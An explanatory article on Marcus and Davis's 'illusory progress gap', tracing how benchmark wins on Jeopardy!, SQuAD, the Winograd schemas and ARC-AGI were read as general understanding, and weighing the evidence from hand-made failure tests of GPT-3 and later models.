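# The illusory progress gap: Marcus and Davis on mistaking benchmark wins for understanding

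## What Marcus and Davis argued in 2019

The illusory progress gap is the common mistake of taking success in artificial intelligence (AI) on an easy or narrow problem for progress on a hard, general one. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis introduced the term in *Rebooting AI*, a book for general readers published in September 2019. When a machine wins a quiz, for example, the win is real, but observers wrongly expect the machine to handle harder, more general problems too.

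Marcus is a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University (NYU). He had sold a machine-learning company to Uber in 2016 and was running another firm, Robust.AI, when the book appeared. Davis is a professor of computer science at NYU who specialises in commonsense reasoning, the effortless inferences people make every day. Both wanted AI to succeed but were critical of deep learning, the dominant technique, in which layered networks adjust themselves to fit large sets of examples. In InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI* they granted that it works well when training data is plentiful and new cases resemble old ones. They did not think it would lead to human-level AI, which in their view needs a body of general knowledge in symbolic form, some of it built in from the start. They were therefore recommending a rival research programme, which a reader may fairly take into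 account when weighing their criticism.

Marcus and Davis finished the text in January 2019. Speech transcription, machine translation and photo tagging already worked well enough for them to call these technologies important. Programs had also beaten the best human players at chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, feats they thought "astonishing but basically frivolous". A book review in Communications of the ACM adds poker, a win over two professional players of the video game StarCraft II, and a limited taxi service from the driverless-car company Waymo. But Marcus and Davis held that no program could read a book or watch a film and follow what was going on.

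These systems were all narrow AI. Each did one kind of task and could not apply its skill to others. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means competence across many kinds of task and setting, including new ones, though researchers dispute the exact definition. Marcus and Davis tied the difference to the setting. Go is a closed system, with a fixed board and fixed rules. It is also a verifiable task, because a computer can check the outcome automatically, as it can check a formal proof or a program that comes with tests. Most of life is open-ended. Marcus and Davis wrote that coping with open systems "is the key to moving the whole field forward", a line quoted in the New York Journal of Books' review of *Rebooting AI*.

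Marcus and Davis used "understanding" to mean having a model of a situation from which unstated facts follow. In a scene from the children's novel *Farmer Boy*, a boy called Almanzo finds a wallet and asks a Mr. Thompson whether he has lost one. Mr. Thompson slaps his pocket and shouts that he has. Any reader knows that he hadn't noticed the loss until that moment, although this isn't in the text. Meverel explains in a review of *Rebooting AI* that the reader supplies the missing facts: people drop things without realising it, they often keep wallets in their pockets, and they can check a pocket by feeling it from outside. In August 2019 Marcus and Davis put questions about the story to a reading program on the Allen Institute's website. It correctly gave the sum of money in the wallet and the owner's name, but it answered "Mr. Thompson" when asked who had found the wallet.

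### Three gaps

The first chapter, "Mind the Gap", names three errors that separate the public picture of AI from the reality.

The gullibility gap is the human tendency to credit a machine with a mind, or with understanding, because its behaviour looks human. The standard example is ELIZA, a 1966 program that played a therapist. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, recalls that people grew attached to it. People are quick to see intelligence in such programs even when they know the programs are artificial. Psychologists call this tendency overattribution.

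The illusory progress gap is the mistake of treating success on an easy task as progress on a harder one. In *Six questions to ask yourself when reading about AI*, an essay adapted from the book, Marcus describes a Facebook program that could answer questions about a five-line summary of *The Lord of the Rings*, for example by saying that the Ring was at Mount Doom. Journalists described it as the key to teaching machines to read. But a program can get better at keeping track of a ring through five lines without getting any closer to reading a novel.

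The robustness gap is the assumption that a system that works some of the time can soon be made to work all the time. In August 2019, Google Translate correctly translated "The electrician whom we called to fix the telephone works on Sunday" into French. When Marcus and Davis changed "electrician" to "engineer", or put the sentence in parentheses, it got the translation wrong. Someone who saw only the correct translation might have thought the problem was nearly solved.

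People can make one of these errors without the others. An engineer might know that a quiz machine has no mind, and know exactly how often it fails at the quiz, but still suppose that its victory has brought medical diagnosis closer. That engineer would have avoided gullibility and overconfidence about reliability, but not illusory progress.

### The argument and its two readings

The reasoning behind the illusory progress gap has three steps:

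1. A system wins at some task, often a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems with each other and with people.
2. A system can win at that task by means that do not carry over to general intelligence.
3. So the win is weak evidence of general intelligence.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2, a factual claim that a critic has to establish separately for each test. One way is to find a shortcut, a pattern in the test that lets a system score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) gives the classic case from animal psychology, a horse of the 1900s called Clever Hans, who seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues his owner gave unknowingly. The paper compares him with image-recognition networks that match or beat people on ordinary photographs but fail badly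 on copies with changes too small for a person to see, because they rely mostly on surface textures and patterns. There are also cruder ways to score well. The forum post *Against credulous AI hype* cites an analysis that found it possible to score 100% on several major benchmarks without solving a single task, usually through flaws in the testing software or the scoring.

A system can also win without exploiting a flaw in the test, yet use a method that doesn't help with other tasks. A chess program can win by searching millions of positions, for example, but that search may be of little use for anything else.

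Step 2 can turn out false, however, and sceptics have been wrong about it. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, conjectured that it would take significant human effort to get AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, to play even chess well. Communications of the ACM notes that a year later AlphaZero used the same principles to master chess with no human input. The transfer was only from one board game to another, but it was more than Walsh had expected.

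The argument could mean that a benchmark win is no evidence of understanding or general intelligence, or, more moderately, that it is some evidence but less than it seems. Marcus's later wording fits the moderate reading. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, he calls benchmark success "a limited indicator of general intelligence".

The strong reading has an absurd consequence when stated in probabilities. Rushing examines a rule that he finds in the work of several critics, including Marcus: behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless the system has some theoretical feature, such as the right kind of internal representation, that gives a reason to expect the ability. To use invented numbers, suppose that a system has a 0.2 chance of having the feature, that the ability requires the feature, and that half of the systems with the feature have the ability. The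 overall chance of the ability is then 0.1. Suppose also that, among systems with the feature, a benchmark win raises the chance of the ability to 0.8. For the overall chance to stay at 0.1 after a win, the chance of the feature must drop to 0.125, because 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1. Winning would then be evidence against the feature, and failing would be evidence for it.

Rushing argues that a softened rule, under which behaviour is always very slight evidence, has similar problems. The moderate reading seems to avoid them, as long as the discount depends on the particular test rather than applying equally to all behaviour.

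Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes that dependence exact. The numbers here are again an illustration and not an estimate for any real system. Let the prior probability that a system understands be 0.1. Suppose that a system with understanding would win the test with probability 0.9, and that a system without it would still win with probability 0.6, because the test is full of shortcuts. After a win, the probability of understanding is

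(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 0.14.

The win has hardly moved it. Now suppose that the designers have removed the shortcuts, so that a system without understanding would win with probability only 0.05. The same win gives

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 0.67.

Both systems got the same score, but a system without understanding would get that score more often on the test with many shortcuts. People who argue over a benchmark are usually disputing how often that would happen. The strong reading claims that systems with and without understanding are equally likely to win, which is hard to believe for most tests. Failing the test with many shortcuts would cut the probability that the system understands from 0.1 to about 0.03, so a poor test may provide stronger evidence against understanding than for it.

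### Watson after *Jeopardy!*

Watson, a question-answering computer built by IBM, is the case that best fits the argument. In February 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the strongest champions in the history of *Jeopardy!*, and finished with $77,147. For each clue it assembled a list of candidate answers and rated them. The Conference Board's *Eight Years Later, What Did We Learn from Watson Winning Jeopardy?* discusses a clue on which Watson's reply made no sense to human viewers, although the right answer, Chicago, was second on its list. According to getAbstract, which summarises *Rebooting AI*, Watson drew on Wikipedia for 95% of its answers, a method that suits a quiz about recorded facts but is much less useful when nobody has written the answer down.

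After the victory, IBM described Watson as "a first step into cognitive systems, a new era of computing", and one of its top executives claimed that it could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds (Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). The chief executive, Ginni Rometty, called health care IBM's "moonshot". For cancer, IBM planned for Watson to read a patient's records alongside the medical literature and produce a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

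Marcus later told the story of Watson as the host of a podcast episode, Aventine's *How IBM's Big Bet Failed*. He was not a neutral narrator, but he interviewed people who had seen the project firsthand. Ari Caroline, who worked on it at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer centre in New York, explained that the facts cancer doctors most want, such as whether a breast tumour is HER2-positive, often appear only in free-text notes and not in the structured fields of a medical record. Watson made recommendations even when it lacked the necessary information, and it was "often, frequently wrong". When doctors complained, IBM would adjust individual rules without changing the underlying system.

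A similar project at MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, had a budget of $30-odd million but cost about $62 million before it collapsed. Casey Ross of STAT News reported in September 2017 that hospitals using Watson for Oncology were not getting the benefits they had expected. He later obtained internal documents that described unsafe recommendations. Ross found no case of harm to a patient, and a doctor always reviewed the recommendations before treatment. In January 2022 IBM announced that it was selling much of what remained of the health business to a buyer that, according to Ross, wanted the data.

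Watson did no better as a tutor. Toppo (2024), in *A Cautionary AI tale*, reports that IBM put more than $100 million and 130 technologists into trying to turn it into a personal tutor. The children's media company Sesame Workshop envisioned a talking Elmo doll that would assess a child's skills. The publisher Pearson promised that college students would soon "dialogue with Watson in real time". In trials, some pupils just typed "IDK", and those who engaged gave shorter and shorter answers. The team found little or no effect on learning, and the project had essentially ended by 2017.

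A product can fail in a hospital or a classroom for reasons that have nothing to do with narrow intelligence, so this record does not prove that the skill behind *Jeopardy!* failed to carry over. Marcus draws that conclusion in the podcast, arguing that the quiz was mainly a matter of memory and that a good memory does not make a good doctor. David Ferrucci, who led the team that built the original Watson, took much the same view. Others gave different explanations. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School pointed to badly prepared data and to how little patient data reached the system. Caroline saw potential in the technology, but he had expected a joint research project and found himself dealing only with IBM's corporate side, not its researchers. Satya Nitta, who ran the tutoring effort, blamed its failure on pupils' lack of engagement.

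The most direct evidence for step 2 comes from Kristen DiCerbo, who worked on the tutor at Pearson. She told Toppo that Watson did well when students asked the expected kinds of questions, but failed or stopped making sense when they strayed. When she tried GPT-4 in 2022, it could hold the open conversation that Watson never managed. That advance came from a different technology, a language model that generates text by predicting the next word, and not from a better quiz machine. Whatever the exact causes, IBM and its partners had treated Watson's quiz performance as evidence of how it would do in oncology and teaching, and had spent on that scale because of it.

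### An older idea

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the same complaint about earlier generations of AI. He called the mistake the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the linguist and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to suppose that AI research has been moving along a continuum that ends in true AI, so that any improvement in a program, however trivial, counts as progress towards it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Marcus used a similar image in the *New Yorker* in 2012, writing that "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon".

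In 2021 Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, revived Dreyfus's point as the first of four fallacies that she thought made AI researchers overconfident. This fallacy is the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. Two of the others help to explain why people fall for it. One is the belief that the same tasks are easy or hard for people and machines. Go and *Jeopardy!* are hard for people, so a machine that wins at them looks formidable, whereas following a conversation feels effortless but was far harder to automate. The "easy" problems in Marcus and Davis's definition are therefore problems that suit a machine's methods, and a human expert may find them very difficult. The other fallacy is taking a test's name as a description of what it measures. Researchers call a test the "General Language Understanding Evaluation", a program beats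 the human score on it, and newspapers report that a machine understands language. Mitchell objects that such tests measure only very limited versions of the abilities in their titles, and that many of them contain shortcuts.

The vivid analogies of the monkey and the ladder assume that deep learning cannot lead to understanding, which was the point in dispute. Climbing a tree won't get anyone to the moon, but nobody knew in 2019 whether deep learning had a similar limit. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that researchers were still debating whether more network layers and more training data could produce understanding, or whether something more fundamental was missing. That debate is about scaling, which means improving a model by giving it more data, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and computation.

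Marcus and Davis shared Dreyfus's diagnosis of other people's optimism but agreed with him on very little else. Meverel points out that their remedy was to give machines an explicit model of the world, while Dreyfus denied that human thought rests on any such model.

### Six questions for readers of AI news

Marcus and Davis also offered six questions to ask about any reported success, which Marcus lists in an essay prompted by 2018 headlines that computers could read better than people. The questions about generality and the distance to genuine AI address the illusory progress gap, while those about demonstrations and new conditions address the robustness gap.

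1. Leaving the rhetoric aside, what did the system actually do? A "reading" system may only highlight relevant words.
2. How general is the result? The test may cover a small part of reading, and a system trained on fiction may be unable to read the news.
3. Is there a demonstration that outsiders can try with their own examples? If not, they have reason to worry about how robust the results are.
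4. If the system is supposed to be better than humans, which humans, and by how much? College professors are a different standard from bored online workers who earn a penny a sentence.
5. How far does success at this task take anyone towards genuine AI?
6. How robust is the system? A driverless car that learned to drive by day might not manage at night, in snow, or at a detour sign missing from its map.

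## Three tests that machines passed: SQuAD, the Winograd schemas and ARC-AGI

The headlines that prompted Marcus's six questions were about the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a reading test. Machines later passed the Winograd schemas, a set of pronoun puzzles, and ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles. The designers of both had tried much harder to rule out shortcuts than SQuAD's had. A win on any of the three tests was illusory progress if a system could pass without the ability that people thought the test measured.

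### SQuAD, January 2018

Researchers used SQuAD to measure reading comprehension. It consists of 107,785 questions that online workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Every answer is a run of words in the paragraph, so a system only has to find the right one. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, give an example about the Super Bowl, the championship game of American football. In the paragraph, Peyton Manning played in a Super Bowl at 39, and John Elway set the previous age record by winning Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. The question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII.

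SQuAD has two measures of accuracy. Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. It combines precision (the share of the system's words that are in the right answer) with recall (the share of the right answer's words that the system included). If the right answer is "John Elway" and a system answers "quarterback John Elway", it scores 0 on exact match. Its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8.

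On 3 January 2018 Microsoft submitted a model that scored 82.650 on SQuAD's exact-match measure, and two days later the Chinese company Alibaba submitted one that scored 82.440. The human score was 82.304, about a third of a percentage point below Microsoft's. People were still ahead on F1, which gives credit for partial matches, at about 91. The gap between the two human scores suggests that many of the human answers counted as errors were just slightly longer or shorter than the reference answer. A machine could beat people on exact match partly by learning where the reference answers tended to begin and end.

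Microsoft called the result "a major milestone" in an announcement that Durusau (2018) quotes and criticises in *For Some Definition of “Read” and “Answer”*. The company predicted tools that would find answers for drivers in car manuals and help doctors and lawyers get through large documents. Newsweek went further, announcing in a headline that robots could now read better than humans and that millions of jobs were at risk.

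Marcus and Davis replied with a short passage. Two children, Chloe and Alexander, go for a walk and see a dog and a tree. Alexander also sees a cat and points it out to Chloe, who goes to pet it. Microsoft's system could answer "Who went for a walk?" because the names are in the text. Marcus argues that it could not have answered "Did Chloe see the cat?" or "Was Chloe frightened by the cat?" because a reader has to infer those answers from Chloe going to pet the cat. SQuAD did not include such questions.

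Jia and Liang had already found that models relied heavily on matching words. They added one misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. A program generated the sentence by replacing key words in the question with similar or opposite ones, supplying a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one, and turning the result into a statement. Online workers then corrected the grammar. For the Super Bowl paragraph, the added sentence said that a quarterback named Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". This was irrelevant to the question, but one model changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

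Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but that drop exaggerates how often the added sentences fooled them. The procedure counted the worst result from up to five versions of the added sentence, and people sometimes make mistakes whichever version they see. With one version chosen at random, people scored 89.2, a loss of 3.4 points, while the models averaged about 47, a loss of nearly 29.

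Jia and Liang published this experiment in July 2017, about six months before the headlines, though some accounts, such as Stanford HAI's *Grading on a Curve?* (2020), place it a few months after them. They could not have tested the Microsoft and Alibaba systems, which might have coped better. But anyone reporting on those systems could have known that a system could score high on SQuAD while reading very shallowly. The 2018 results showed that the systems were good at finding answers stated outright in a text, which is useful for a search engine but is a small part of what people mean by reading.

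### The Winograd schemas, 2019

The computer scientist Hector Levesque had proposed a test in 2010 that he expected to be much harder to cheat on. Its best-known item is the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The system has to decide what is too large. If "small" replaces "large", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Levesque called such pairs Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example.

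People seem to solve the puzzle by knowing that an object won't fit in a container if the object is too big or the container too small. Levesque designed the rules to exclude easier methods. The two sentences must differ by only a word or two, and the words that change must not be more closely associated with one of the nouns, as "fast" is with "racecar". The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a crude rule such as "pick the nearest noun" is right only half the time, while people are right about 95% of the time.

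Davis wrote 89 of the early schemas. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis, Marcus and colleagues recall their belief that a system able to solve the schemas would have a reasonable amount of common sense. At the only formal competition, in 2016, the best of six systems got 58% on a set of related pronoun problems. On the original schemas, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance reached 57.1% in 2018. Scores then rose to 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November.

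Language models made this jump. They had first learned patterns from huge collections of text, and researchers then trained them further on pronoun puzzles like those in the test. One team collected about 44,000 such puzzles from online workers. The researchers did not give the models explicit facts about trophies, suitcases or space.

Kocijan and colleagues deny that the result showed common sense, for several reasons. Of the 273 sentences in the standard set, 37 broke Levesque's rule against word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to "get it repaired". People often talk about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees, so the association alone gives the answer. When another group of researchers tightened the scoring and removed some of the remaining clues, the models' performance dropped significantly. Models that picked the right noun often could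 not pick the right explanation for it. A model trained to resolve pronouns might use a fact about size for that task but be unable to use it for anything else, such as planning how to load a box.

For these reasons Kocijan and colleagues concluded that disambiguating the trophy sentence was "not even guaranteed to be progress" towards reliable common sense. Davis and Marcus, two of those colleagues, were applying the idea of the illusory progress gap to a test that Davis had helped to build.

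Their evidence is uneven, though. A system that solved the 37 faulty sentences by association and guessed the rest would score about 57% on average (0.136 + 0.864 × 0.5), which is close to the best score of 2018 but far below 90%. The experiment with stricter scoring covered only models trained specifically for the task, and Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not apply to later models that succeeded without such training. They also think it "perhaps even likely" that systems based on large language models would solve new schemas on subjects missing from the collection. The models had evidently learned something that applied beyond the 273 sentences, even if it fell well short of general common sense.

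### ARC-AGI, 2019 to 2026

François Chollet, an AI researcher, released the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one simple kind of puzzle, the rule is to fill in every enclosed area. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects and simple geometry. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers should be useless, and a few examples are too little data for statistical pattern-matching. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) wrote that the benchmark was meant to measure generalisation to new tasks, "the essence of intelligence".

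Progress was slow for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. By the end of 2024 the best competition score was 55.5%, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts the top score above 96% by early 2026. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, made the decisive difference. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation, reports that language models that answer without this step still did poorly in March 2026, despite years of growth in training data. The test therefore separated two kinds of system, much as Chollet intended.

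The second version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about five minutes on average, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 3% that May, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%.

The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that part of this rise came from a new kind of shortcut. A company can have a model invent puzzles in the ARC style, check the solutions automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. After training on millions of these, a model will find few of the real puzzles unfamiliar. As evidence, the foundation notes that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor ARC-AGI. This shows that the model's training data included plenty of ARC material, but not how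 much the material helped. Faisal (2026) provides more direct evidence in *ARC Prize 2026*, reporting that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. That model is tiny by current standards, so a good share of the puzzles evidently do not require general intelligence.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a handful of actions, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people take, so trying everything lowers it. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. If it could,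 the games were probably too similar.

People could solve every game, while the best models in March scored under 1%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two results for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%. They came from different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Faisal gives the corresponding scores for GPT-6.2 Astra as 70.3% and 100%. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, and that users had complained about its faults.

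Constantin (2026) makes the sceptical case in her title, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The harness clearly matters, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect on an earlier model in July. But GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% without the adapter, six months after the best models had scored under 1%, so the adapter accounts for only part of the gain. The standard harness is better suited to comparing different companies' models on equal terms, but it is not obviously the fairer choice for comparing models with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

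ARC-AGI-3 provides much better evidence of understanding than SQuAD did. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking what was happening. This seems to meet Marcus and Davis's definition of understanding, at least within the game. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result impressive and found it "extraordinarily vindicating", because he had argued for years that AI needed symbolic models of the world. He denied that it was proof of AGI. He wrote that the key unknown was how robust the ability was, and he expected trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

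The design of the ARC-AGI-3 games gives some support to that caution. They contain no language, nothing happens until the player acts, and they are closed systems, like Go. But a Go program can practise one game millions of times, whereas ARC-AGI-3 requires a system to learn the rules of many unfamiliar games as it plays them.

### The charge of moving the goalposts

All of these tests lost prestige once machines passed them. If an "easy" problem is any problem that a machine has solved, no success could count as progress on the hard problem, and the claim of illusory progress becomes impossible to refute. The ARC Prize Foundation has replaced its test twice and plans a fourth version for early 2027. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and human-level intelligence as "definitionally a moving target".

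Some criticism of benchmarks does invite this objection. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) compare tests of "general" ability to a museum in a Sesame Street book. The museum supposedly contains everything in the world, but its last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. They conclude that a finite set of tasks cannot represent general ability, though they accept that benchmarks are useful for other purposes. This is a sound warning about calling a test "general", but it applies equally to every finite test, so it gives no reason to trust SQuAD less than ARC-AGI-3, and no result could refute it.

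The best reply is that designers and critics should judge a test before the results arrive, by naming the methods that might win without the ability in question and explaining how the test blocks them. In the Bayesian example above, this means estimating, before anyone has won, how often a system without understanding would win. Later objections can be legitimate, but they need new evidence, such as an experiment that exposes a shortcut. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier made a similar demand in 2012, when he asked the designers of the Winograd challenge whether a system's success would by itself convince them that it was intelligent.

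The criticism of SQuAD holds up well by this standard. The rule that every answer must appear in the text was public from the start, and Jia and Liang published their experiment before the headlines appeared.

The Winograd case is more awkward. The designers had argued that their test required common sense, and they withdrew the claim only after machines had passed. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis by email that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and leave the problem of understanding untouched. Kocijan and colleagues quote the email and say that he was right. The designers moved the goalposts, but they admitted their mistake and gave specific evidence for it.

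The foundation decided in advance that a system would beat ARC-AGI-3 if it matched or exceeded human efficiency, on average, in games it was seeing for the first time. Astra appears to have done this with the adapted harness. Anyone who accepted that standard in March should now accept that a machine can learn small, unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do. A fourth version of the test would not undo that result. The foundation never equated passing with AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

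The planned fourth version, which Faisal reports will test the creation of new ideas, may raise a harder problem. Earlier versions were useful because their tasks were, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts it, "easy for humans, hard for AI". If ordinary people also find the new tasks hard, a machine's low score will no longer reveal a gap between machines and people. A related doubt concerns tests that designers make harder as models improve, by collecting new examples that defeat the latest model. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems proved that progress on such tests can stall after a few rounds, according to the institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

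### What a score can establish

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the same institute, has tried to work out which conclusions benchmarks support. His new book on the subject prompted Quanta Magazine's interview *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), in which he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In his own summary, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he accepts most of the standard criticisms and asks why benchmarks have nevertheless driven so much progress.

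Hardt answers that rankings transfer from one test to another much better than scores do. When researchers trained the main image-recognition systems of the 2010s from scratch on a deliberately different and messier set of pictures, the systems finished in the same order as on ImageNet, the standard benchmark. Their accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar sets. A benchmark can therefore be good evidence that one model is better than another but weak evidence of how much of an ability either has. Hardt thinks that scores are especially misleading in comparisons between people and machines. The SQuAD headlines rested on such a comparison, in which the scores differed by 0.346 points.

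The ARC-AGI-3 results fit this pattern in a small way. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapted harness and 49.8% with the standard one, according to Faisal. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher with both, but each model's score differed by about 30 points or more between the two harnesses. Two models are too few to establish a rule, and the scores alone do not show which harness better represents what the models can do.

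However, *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) notes that rankings are stable only when all the models have trained on the same data. Today's models learn from vast, mostly undisclosed collections of text, so one may beat another because it has seen more material like the test. Hardt compares this to a weaker student who has crammed for an exam. He proposes training every model on the same practice examples before testing it. That would make comparisons on SQuAD fairer but defeat the purpose of ARC-AGI, which is to see how a system handles a task it has not prepared for.

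## Failures that later models fixed, and the case for scaling

Marcus and Davis also collected examples of failures. When a system that seems to understand text fails a question a child could answer, people have reason to doubt its more impressive results. But newer models have since answered many of these questions correctly, which weakens the evidence.

### Tests made by hand

For *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis tested publicly available products, including Google Talk to Books, which answered questions with passages from published books. They repeated the tests in August 2019 and posted the results on a web page of updates to the book. When they asked who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver, three of the passages referred to Judas, down from six in April 2018. When they wrote "30 coins" instead, only one did, and when they also replaced "betrayed" with "sold out", none did. The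 program seemed to depend heavily on the exact words of the question.

It also did better on a question about the seven Horcruxes in the Harry Potter stories. Two passages now gave the answer, probably because new books had come out that listed them. The improvement didn't require better reading. The Allen Institute's reading program, which had answered that Mr. Thompson found his own wallet, had hardly changed since the book. When Marcus and Davis asked it what was in the wallet, its answer was "He opened it and hurriedly counted the money."

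GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, was harder to criticize because it wrote fluent prose on almost any subject. That August, in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis asked whether it was an important step towards AGI and answered, "We doubt it." OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. Most were the beginnings of little stories for GPT-3 to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. GPT-3's solution was to remove the door, cut it in half with a table saw, and take away the top half.

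The full results appear in Marcus and Davis (2020), *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. Summers-Stay made 157 runs with about 80 different prompts, nearly all at two settings. One setting made GPT-3 return the most probable continuation, while the other allowed some randomness. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had made the prompts difficult on purpose and dropped any that AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, handled well. The failure rate therefore doesn't show how often GPT-3 would fail on ordinary questions.

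The table example was also weaker than the grape juice example. GPT-3 failed the grape juice prompt at both settings, but with some randomness it continued the table story by saying that the owner would have to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success.

Marcus and Davis also found that GPT-3 could call the juice "a safe mixture" if the prompt turned the story into a multiple-choice question. They argued that nobody could know in advance which wording would work. This unpredictability is a good reason not to rely on the model, but weaker evidence that the model lacked the knowledge. The right answer doesn't prove that it did have the knowledge, either, since there were only two options.

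Kyunghyun Cho, a machine-learning researcher, had already criticised this style of argument in the book. In *a short note on "Rebooting AI" by Marcus & Davis*, written after a quick read on a flight, he divided the AI failures cited in the book into two groups. Machine-learning researchers had themselves reported nearly all of the first group and were trying to fix them. Marcus and Davis had found the second group by trying out products, and Cho was unhappy to see a scientific argument rest on "a few manually selected examples". He still found some of the examples refreshing and recommended the book to lay readers.

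Marcus later conceded much of the point about method, though he was not answering Cho. In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, he wrote that he and Davis could at best develop "a pretty good hunch". He blamed the companies, which had refused them proper access and left them dependent on favours from people who had it. A few examples can still refute a claim that a system always gets something right, but they can't establish how often it goes wrong or whether its successors will.

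### The same prompts on newer models

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tested the second question in June 2022. In *My Bet*, he took nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed in a January 2020 essay by Marcus and gave them to an advanced version of GPT-3. GPT-2 had added one trophy to two and got five, while the newer model got three. By Alexander's count, the newer model answered between five and seven of the nine correctly, depending on how strict he was. He then tried six of the failures from the Technology Review article. The newer model now suggested taking the legs off the dining table, and he gave it 4.5 points out of 6 overall.

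Alexander described a cycle in which someone releases an impressive model, a critic (usually Marcus) finds trivial tasks that it fails and says they require true intelligence, and a bigger model of the same kind then does them. The critic finds slightly harder tasks, and the cycle repeats. Alexander argued that a failure can't reflect a permanent limit if the next model doesn't share it. He did not claim that the cycle proved Marcus wrong. A better version of ELIZA, the 1966 therapist program, could also fix individual failures without becoming intelligent.

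Davis and Marcus responded by rerunning the whole set. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) reports 40 successes in 80 tests, or 50%, up from 45% in 2020, while failures fell from 45% to 40%. The answers were less bizarre, but some had got worse. For example, when asked how many frogs are on a log if two of six leave and three join, GPT-3 gave the correct answer, seven, in 2020 but gave five in 2022.

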